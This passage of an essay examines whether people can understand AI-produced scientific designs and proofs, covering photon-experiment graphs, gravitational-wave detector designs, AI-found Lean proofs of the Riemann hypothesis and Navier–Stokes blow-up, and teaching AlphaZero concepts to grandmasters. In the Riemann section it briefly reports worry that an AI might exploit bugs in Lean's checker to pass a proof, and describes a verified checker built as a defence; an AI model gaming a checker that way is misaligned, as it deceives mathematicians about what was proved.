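The unwanted outcome now makes up 2% of the cases in which all six detectors click, compared with 25% when all the crystals are equally strong, but the wanted outcomes occur only a quarter as often. Once physicists have seen this method, they can apply it to more photons or more values by finding the unwanted combinations and weakening their lines, as Krenn and colleagues did without running the program again.

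The design for entangling photons and signalling success, which Krenn's group extended to more than two levels, uses a different idea. The main difficulty was that the signal could appear when no photons had come out. In Theseus's graph, two sets of lines lead to this false signal, but their opposite signs make them cancel.

Graphs do not always make a solution obvious. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) describes a successor to Theseus that also uses graphs. Quanta Magazine reports that when this program found a new way to entangle photons with no shared past, Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". His group needed a separate mathematical analysis to confirm the result, and a team in Nanjing later built the experiment.

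### Knowing every part without understanding the whole

Applied to designs, de Regt's criterion of seeing typical consequences without exact calculation gives a different result for each of the three cases.

The 2017 entanglement method passes because physicists who know it can say what an extra crystal will do. MELVIN's original solution did not pass when Krenn first read it, although the printout listed every part. He understood the same design weeks later, once he could see the crystals and paths as one pattern.

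Theseus's solution for six photons passes almost at once, because the graph already shows the pattern. The graph leaves out the lenses, mirrors and distances on the optical table and shows only which crystals feed which paths, and how strongly.

The detectors only partly pass this test. A physicist can tell without calculating that heavier mirrors would weaken the amplification in the supernova design. But the team found which settings in the three simplified designs needed the greatest precision by changing them one at a time, by 0.1% or 1%, and rerunning the simulator. Engineers would do the same with a human-designed detector, so this alone does not show a lack of understanding. For most of the other designs, however, physicists have little besides the simulator, so they are in much the same position as the oracle's users, even though they can inspect every part.

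A design can therefore be transparent, in that people know all its parts and the laws they obey, even though nobody understands how the parts together produce the result. Humphreys defines opacity as ignorance of some relevant element, which fits AlphaFold better than these detectors, because researchers can look up any element of a detector. They do not know which few facts about the arrangement matter most, and a complete list of parts does not show this.

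One reason may be that a detector is harder to divide into pieces than a photon experiment. In the graphs, each crystal contributes separately, and a physicist can find the outcomes by checking which lines together touch every corner. In a detector, light returns to the same mirrors repeatedly, so changing one mirror can change the light everywhere else. A diagram of the light's path doesn't show how these round trips add up.

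There may also be no big idea to find, because a program that can adjust hundreds of settings might win by combining many small effects that have no simple description. Krenn and Champion argue, however, that a machine's solution must contain new ideas if it beats the best human one. The record of the search gives them some support, because the scores barely improved for long periods and then jumped, as if the program had found a new strategy. But a strategy can work even if people can't state it briefly. Half a year is also a short time for a few people to study dozens of designs, when thousands of physicists have spent 40 years thinking about LIGO.

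Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity*, later tested a detector layout related to the arrangement at the corner of many of Urania's designs. Two members of their team had proposed the layout with other physicists in 2023. Their tabletop version has arms about ten centimetres long. They confirmed that when the laser is tuned to the cavity, the mirror through which light enters behaves as if it were transparent, so the whole layout acts like an ordinary interferometer with folded arms. A physicist who knows this can predict the output without following every reflection. Urania's complete designs still lack this kind of simplification.

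As of March 2026, nobody had built any of Urania's designs. Caltech Experimental Gravity suggests testing the main physics of one in a small prototype at Caltech. That would show whether the simulator had left out anything important, but human designers would still have to work out why the layout is better than their own.

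## Proofs that are checked but not understood

Mathematicians can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. A computer can check every step of a proof that is too long for anyone to read, so nobody has to worry that the theorem will fail in the next case, as biologists do with AlphaFold's predictions. Mathematicians first faced such a proof in 1976. Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced several more, on some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

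### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, while colouring a map of English counties, guessed that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Two ideas then rule it out:

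- A set of arrangements of countries is unavoidable if every such map must contain at least one of them.
- An arrangement is reducible if no such map can contain it, because anyone who could colour a smaller map with four colours could then colour this one too.

If every arrangement in an unavoidable set is reducible, no map needs five colours.

Alfred Kempe had tried this in 1879 with a very short list. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If it has three, we can remove it, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours don't use. If it has four, they might use all four colours, say red to the north, green to the east, blue to the south and yellow to the west. If no chain of red and blue countries links the northern neighbour to the southern one, we can swap red and blue in all the red and blue chains that start at the northern neighbour,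 which frees red for the middle country. If there is such a chain, it separates east from west, so we can swap green and yellow on the eastern side and use green. Kempe thought two swaps would deal with five neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other.

Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by 1,834 larger arrangements, which they later cut to 1,482. To show that the set was unavoidable, they gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. In a map where three countries meet at every corner, the charges add up to 12. Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and the list covers every way this can happen. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that each arrangement was reducible. Some arrangements had a ring of 14 countries around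 them, and such a ring has 199,291 colourings even if we count those that differ only by swapping colours as one.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what "proof" means. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, reading it from beginning to end and seeing that it was right. Nobody could survey the computer's work, so they had to rely on evidence that the machine was reliable, as a physicist does with an instrument. Tymoczko compared mathematicians to imaginary Martians who have a brilliant colleague called Simon. When Simon's proofs become too long for the others to check, they start accepting "Simon says" as a step in an argument.

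Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is only a way for people to check a proof and isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had changed only the method of checking. That method has since improved. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof whose every step was checked by a program. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but the proof still consists of hundreds of separate cases.

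William Thurston, a Fields medalist, thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He thought mathematicians should be judged by how far they help people understand mathematics, and he used his own career as a warning. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but his papers assumed insights few readers shared. Although the theorems were correct, other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and fewer people were left who could think about his results.

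### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 raised the same worry. The equations give the velocity u of a fluid at each place and time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure divided by the density, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is an outside force. Stickiness smooths the motion out, while the term (u·∇)u can concentrate it in ever smaller regions. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the problem. They proved that the flow need not stay smooth, even if the outside force is smooth.

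OpenAI published both a written proof and a formal one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two proofs use different arguments. The computer's check therefore makes the theorem certain but doesn't show whether the written argument is right. A mathematician who worked through the written proof might be studying reasons that nobody has verified.

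Some of the ideas in this area are easy to convey. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results at the same time, also with considerable help from AI. Buckmaster explained them by telephone to Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, and Tao (2026) summarized the strategy in a paragraph. Alpöge and Buckmaster start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and then they add a still finer ripple to that one. If each round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite time.

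Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution produced mainly by AI could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". He pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters would gain little from knowing the answer, since they already know how well their simulations work. The problem was valuable for what people would learn by solving it, and they have less reason to develop new ideas for it once it is solved.

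Within eleven weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though, mathematicians working with AI had gone beyond its theorem and written up part of the work for human readers. On 20 November, Tao (2026) listed three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, in order of how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that a fluid with no viscosity can blow up without any outside force. The next was a similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, but its written version was incomplete.

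### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the original theory in 1954, and versions of it describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it successfully through approximations and computer simulations. But nobody had proved that the exact theory exists, in the sense of satisfying a consistent set of axioms.

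The proof is 1,147 pages long. It settles half of another Millennium Prize Problem, as DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) notes. The other half is to prove that the theory's massless particles, called gluons, combine into particles with mass.

A committee led by David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, examined OpenAI's proof that a quantum version of the theory exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". For example, a theorem stating only that some quantum theory satisfies the axioms would be true of a theory in which particles never affect one another, which is not Yang–Mills theory. The committee found that OpenAI's first formal theorem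 was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

果壳 reports that most physicists admired the technique but thought the result confirmed what everyone had assumed. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote on social media that it tidied things up for people who are fussy about mathematics and that no physicist cared. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a blog post by a former physicist, attributes this reaction to two things: experiments had already persuaded physicists that the theory was sound, and mathematicians usually take so long to make a theory rigorous that physicists have moved on.

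4gravitons thinks this attitude is out of date because AI has made mathematics fast. Once physicists can state a theory in Lean, machines can be trained on it and might settle long arguments about what the theory implies. That would be useful, and it would require precise axioms but not that anyone understand 1,147 pages. The committee plans meetings to help physicists understand the proof.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

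The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as a sum over the whole numbers and equals a product over the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate must be off by less than 550.

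On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It also covers a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. There was no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
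2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **The match.** Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. **The logic.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Using several checkers answers part of Tymoczko's worry about relying on a machine. AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that they found some in Lean's own checker. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem it was given, although Breitner has never seen one do so unprompted. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that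 con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

No person could do that. A written version would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 16 years to read it. Alpöge first said it would fill more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted this was a joke.

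Alpöge himself suspects that much of that length is unnecessary. He also had some idea of where the argument was going. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas.

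Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, produced a 164-page guide to the proof within a day and a 265-page version the day after. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen simpler claims in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see why the hypothesis follows from those claims but must trust the computer that they are true. Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems, so AI may also help people understand the proofs it produces.

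On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, people using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. Masullo's proof was readable, but for a moment the one mathematicians could trust was Alpöge's, which they could not read.

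### The medallists' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) is a declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, published three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Until now, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can do this work, a solved problem will no longer show that understanding has progressed. The medallists also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write up results properly or credit earlier work.

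More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, had not. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to the claim that understanding is the primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely to solve problems. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

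Yet Gowers also tells a story that supports the declaration. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says among other things that two cubes never add up to a third. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those differences, and so on:

| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Differences between cubes | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences between those | 12, 18, 24 |
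| And between those | 6, 6 |

He discovered that taking repeated differences between successive nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes. He got no closer to Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. Someone who had only looked up a proof would have missed this.

Proofs and Prompts published two other replies together in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. He regards verified machine proofs as new tools for mathematicians,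 and understanding as "in some sense, a luxury". Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they missed a chance to criticize their own institutions. Universities and journals spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of results they published, and machines are now extremely good at producing results.

Nguyen's example is weaker than it looks, because specialists understand the parts of the classification and can answer questions about them, even if no individual has absorbed the whole. Nobody yet understands most parts of Alpöge's proof. Nguyen is still right about tools. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians can now rely on the test unconditionally, whether or not they understand why the hypothesis holds.

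In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds that the community's responses are generally positive, although everyone expects their daily work to change. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss the fear that AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people have said of chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, while mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking.

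### Proofs that show why

Philosophers have tried to say what the medallists are afraid of losing. Marc Lange gives the example of a calculator whose keys 1 to 9 form a square, with 1, 2 and 3 in one row. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards produces a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

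One proof is to do the sixteen divisions. It leaves no doubt, but the result still looks like a coincidence. Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. This deals with all sixteen numbers at once and shows that they have something in common. It also applies to numbers that do not lie in a line on the keypad, such as 246642.

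In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), Mark Steiner proposed that a proof explains a theorem if it depends on a characteristic property of the things the theorem is about, and if changing that property changes the result. The second proof meets this standard because it depends on the even spacing, and without that the result fails, since 37 does not divide 124421. The sixteen divisions don't show what the result depends on. Steiner's proposal resembles Woodward's account of explanation in science, but Woodward's account uses interventions, which aren't possible on numbers.

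Lange's account, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), starts from whatever strikes us about a theorem. Here, the striking feature is that 37 divides all the numbers, and a proof explains this if it uses some similar feature that they all share. Lange thinks that if nothing about a theorem is striking, it makes no sense to ask why it is true, beyond asking for a proof. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the question someone is asking, much as van Fraassen holds for science. On Lange's account, this is partly true, because different people may find different things striking.

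Hempel's account of explanation does not distinguish between the two proofs. Both deduce the result from accepted truths, so a philosopher who equated explanation with deduction would have to say that they explain it equally well.

The four-colour theorem is striking because four colours are enough for every map, yet the known proofs check hundreds of arrangements separately, like the sixteen divisions on a larger scale. There may be no better explanation to find. The Riemann hypothesis also describes a striking pattern, in which all the zeros in question lie on one line. Alpöge's proof may contain a reason for this somewhere in its 17 million lines, since it builds on theories that number theorists developed to explain such patterns. A proof can be unreadable because it has so many cases, or because nobody has yet separated its main idea from everything else. Mathematicians have much more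 hope of fixing the second problem.

### What a mathematician knows from an opaque proof

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey take up Tymoczko's question in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). We know something a priori if our reasons for believing it do not depend on observation, as with 7 + 5 = 12. Unlike Tymoczko, Duede and Davey think the four-colour theorem was known in this way, because Appel and Haken's program only automated reasoning that people could have done themselves. But if a neural network merely classified the Riemann hypothesis as true, mathematicians would have to judge the network's reliability from its past record, which would be empirical evidence.

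Their solution is to attach a proof checker to the network. The checker automates what a human referee does, so its users can know the theorem a priori even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long to survey. Alpöge's proof fits this description almost exactly. Tymoczko could object that the evidence that the computer worked properly is still only empirical. But a mathematician who checks a long proof by hand also relies on memory, eyesight and pages of notes, and few people would call the resulting knowledge empirical.

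Either way, mathematicians would know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But by Hills's standard they would not understand why, because they could not explain the proof in their own words or use its ideas on a similar problem. They could still use the theorem itself, as with Miller's test.

An opaque theory of nature would leave scientists worse off than an opaque proof leaves mathematicians. A proof settles a theorem for every case at once, while a theory that has passed every test so far may fail the next. When the Gross committee certified a theorem about Yang–Mills theory, it did not show that nature obeys the theory. Physicists believe it does because of experiments. Daniel Harlow told Kagan-Kans that nobody knows what the rules for checking a theory of quantum gravity would be, so no program could certify one.

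Mathematicians also understood the statement they wanted proved. The Riemann hypothesis takes up one line of Lean, and people had studied it for 167 years before anyone proved it. However obscure the proof is, they can read its conclusion, work out what follows from it and notice if a formal version differs from the statement they meant, as the Gross committee did. If a machine's theory used quantities that no person had a concept for, scientists could not even understand its claims about the world.

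## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Physics students learn the concept of energy from their teachers. If a machine's theory relies on quantities that no person has a concept for, people might learn those concepts too, with the machine's help. Chess is a good place to try this because programs have long been stronger than any human player, and researchers can measure whether a lesson changes a player's moves.

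In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts inside the program. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

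### Finding a concept inside the program

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers. In layer 19, one of the two layers Schut and colleagues concentrated on, the list has 16,384 entries. They represent a concept as a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

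They searched for these directions without deciding in advance what the concepts would be:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever separates them is something the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and some sequences that its search had considered and rejected.
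3. They looked for weights that score the preferred sequence at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the weights as few and small as possible.

If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's lists after t moves of a preferred and a rejected sequence, the weights v solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Suppose a layer had only three entries, and the lists were (5, 2, 7) for the preferred sequence and (1, 2, 9) for the rejected one. A weight on the first entry alone would meet the condition, since 5 is more than 1, but a weight on the third alone would not, since 7 is less than 9. Setting every weight to zero also meets the condition, so a search has to exclude that solution. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

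This produced far too many candidates, and Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero whose moves matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

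The other filter was for novelty. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test measures novelty indirectly, because a concept could be rare in the sampled games but familiar to some players.

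### Testing four world champions

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they tried to find the best move. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In phase 3 they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

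| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues call this gain statistically significant, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.12. That figure looks too small. If each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for the results they describe. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by much less.

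Even a real gain may not have come from the concepts. The puzzles in phase 3 may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided them at random. Or the players may have learned only that the answers were usually strange moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with champions, who look for unobvious ideas all the time.

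A control group could have settled this. If other grandmasters had spent the time between the two tests studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, the difference between the groups would have shown what the concepts added. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with the machine student but not with the grandmasters, since few players are good enough and each puzzle takes them a long time. They describe the human study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

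The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not playing strength. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a player could name AlphaZero's move while thinking aloud and then choose another. That answer counts as a failure, even though the player had seen the idea.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment outside chess that did have a control group. It used 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, the first generation included three machines. The other 15 populations had only people. The advantage of the machines' strategies lasted to the final generation, after the machines had gone. People can therefore learn a machine's discovery and pass it on, but they can use a strategy without knowing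 why it works.

### What the players could put into words

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it tempts Black to push a pawn and so weaken the shelter around the king. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and have the better position. If Black's pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses.

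The players could discuss such plans in detail. One explained that a quiet queen move in another puzzle stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance that was "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3.

But these were comments on particular moves. The study does not report that any player stated what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and Schut and colleagues have trouble doing so too. Their best description of this concept is that it uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit many good plans. Schut and colleagues also mapped how the concept relates to named concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links narrow it down only a little.

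The players could explain single moves and, apparently, find more of the same kind, but nobody had named what connected them. The user of Lipton's orrery was in a similar position, having grasped something they could not put into words. On Hills's account, the players had some of the abilities that make up understanding, since they could apply the idea to new cases, but they could not explain it to a colleague.

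Naming AlphaZero's concepts might help. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines may have different concepts, so researchers should coin new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into old ones. But a word is useful only to someone who has learned when it applies, and grandmasters would still need something like the puzzles to learn that.

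### The zone of proximal development

Been Kim, who worked on the study at Google DeepMind, takes her approach to teaching from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. His "zone of proximal development" is the range of tasks that a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. A child who can add, for example, might be ready to learn multiplication but not differential equations. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because ideas just beyond human chess were most likely to fall within their zone, whereas a beginner would see the queen sacrifice only as the loss of a queen.

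Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. The grandmasters had no such help, and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as an improvement.

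The zone moves as people learn, so a series of lessons might take them a long way from where they began, though how far is unknown. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another grandmaster-level network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could identify human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. A teacher could start from the concepts that people and the network share, but the ideas most worth teaching may be the ones least like those concepts.

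### A teacher for science

Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" for science. It would explain its own discoveries or those of other systems, answer questions, draw diagrams, give more examples of an idea, and set exercises to track what its pupils had understood. It would also have the software that physicists use to run calculations and simulations.

They prefer this to examining a network's internals, because people don't learn from a colleague by studying the colleague's neurons. They also doubt that a complete account of the internals would be enough. People have limited memory and calculate slowly, so they need simplified models. A machine without those limits might reach its answer through a model too large for anyone to use, but a teacher could look for a smaller model.

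The AlphaZero study suggests that the two approaches work better together. Schut and colleagues based its puzzles on directions they found by looking inside the network. They could not have learned which positions to choose by asking AlphaZero. A language model can at least generate a description of its reasoning, but someone still has to check it.

The test of such a teacher is what its pupils can do afterwards. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard of this kind in 1988, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends as a central aim for AI in science:

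- A weak learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone.

In Michie's terms, a machine that produced Balmer's formula would have been a strong learner. Teaching the grandmasters did not show that AlphaZero was an ultra-strong one, because they received only its moves. They were studying data, though very carefully selected data.

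For science, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests asking whether researchers taught by an AI can solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that were previously beyond them. This is a good test of understanding because it doesn't depend on whether the researchers feel they have understood. But it is slow, and Krenn and Champion say it cannot be applied on a large scale, presumably because every trial needs human pupils.

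Hardly anyone has tried to build such a teacher. Krenn and Champion wrote in early 2026 that they had "not seen practical effort in this direction". Krenn's group did learn from Theseus, but the physicists had to recognise the ideas in its graphs themselves. The nearest thing so far may be the guide that Michael Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems in November 2026 to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It would pass Michie's test only if its readers proved something that they could not have proved without it.

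Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they couldn't fully explain their methods to their peers. Unlike a chess player, who can win with a pattern without explaining it, a physicist has to publish an argument.

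For some problems, though, puzzles would be easy to make. A physicist could look at one of Urania's gravitational-wave detectors and predict whether moving a mirror would make it more or less sensitive, and the simulator would supply the answer. Half a year of analysis did not give physicists a feel for the designs, but a few hundred such puzzles might. Puzzles about protein folding would be harder to make, because AlphaFold contains no simulation of folding to provide the answers.

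### Ideas that may not fit

Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in Nature in 2000, is set in a world where teaching has failed. Genetically modified "metahumans" have taken over research, and no ordinary human has submitted an original paper for 25 years. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest interpret the metahumans' work, a practice Chiang calls hermeneutics. They can read the work in translation, but even the most brilliant of them find the translations puzzling.

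*Science as Hermeneutics* (4gravitons, 2020) calls this way of doing science "oddly familiar". Krenn and Champion believe we are close to entering Chiang's world. Newsroom America reports that Krenn calls it the "dystopia of future science", but he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break a machine's solution into manageable chunks.

That works only if the solution can be split into parts that can be learned separately. Suppose a quantity depends on thirty others. If each contributes independently, a teacher can explain them one at a time until the pupil knows them all. But if the effect of each depends on the other twenty-nine, no part of the rule is correct by itself, and teaching it more slowly will not help. Pupils could calculate with the rule, but they would have no sense beforehand of what the result would be.

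Nobody knows whether nature contains important laws like this. People have repeatedly found ways to simplify difficult ideas, as they did by using graphs for entanglement, so one failed lesson would not show that an idea is unteachable. The AlphaZero study cannot show how common unteachable ideas are, because Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could be taught and discarded the rest.

Chiang's narrator takes comfort in knowing that humans invented the technology that produced the metahumans. This is a reason for pride, but it does not show that people can follow what their inventions produce. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, could not beat it at chess.

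### Lessons that convince without being true

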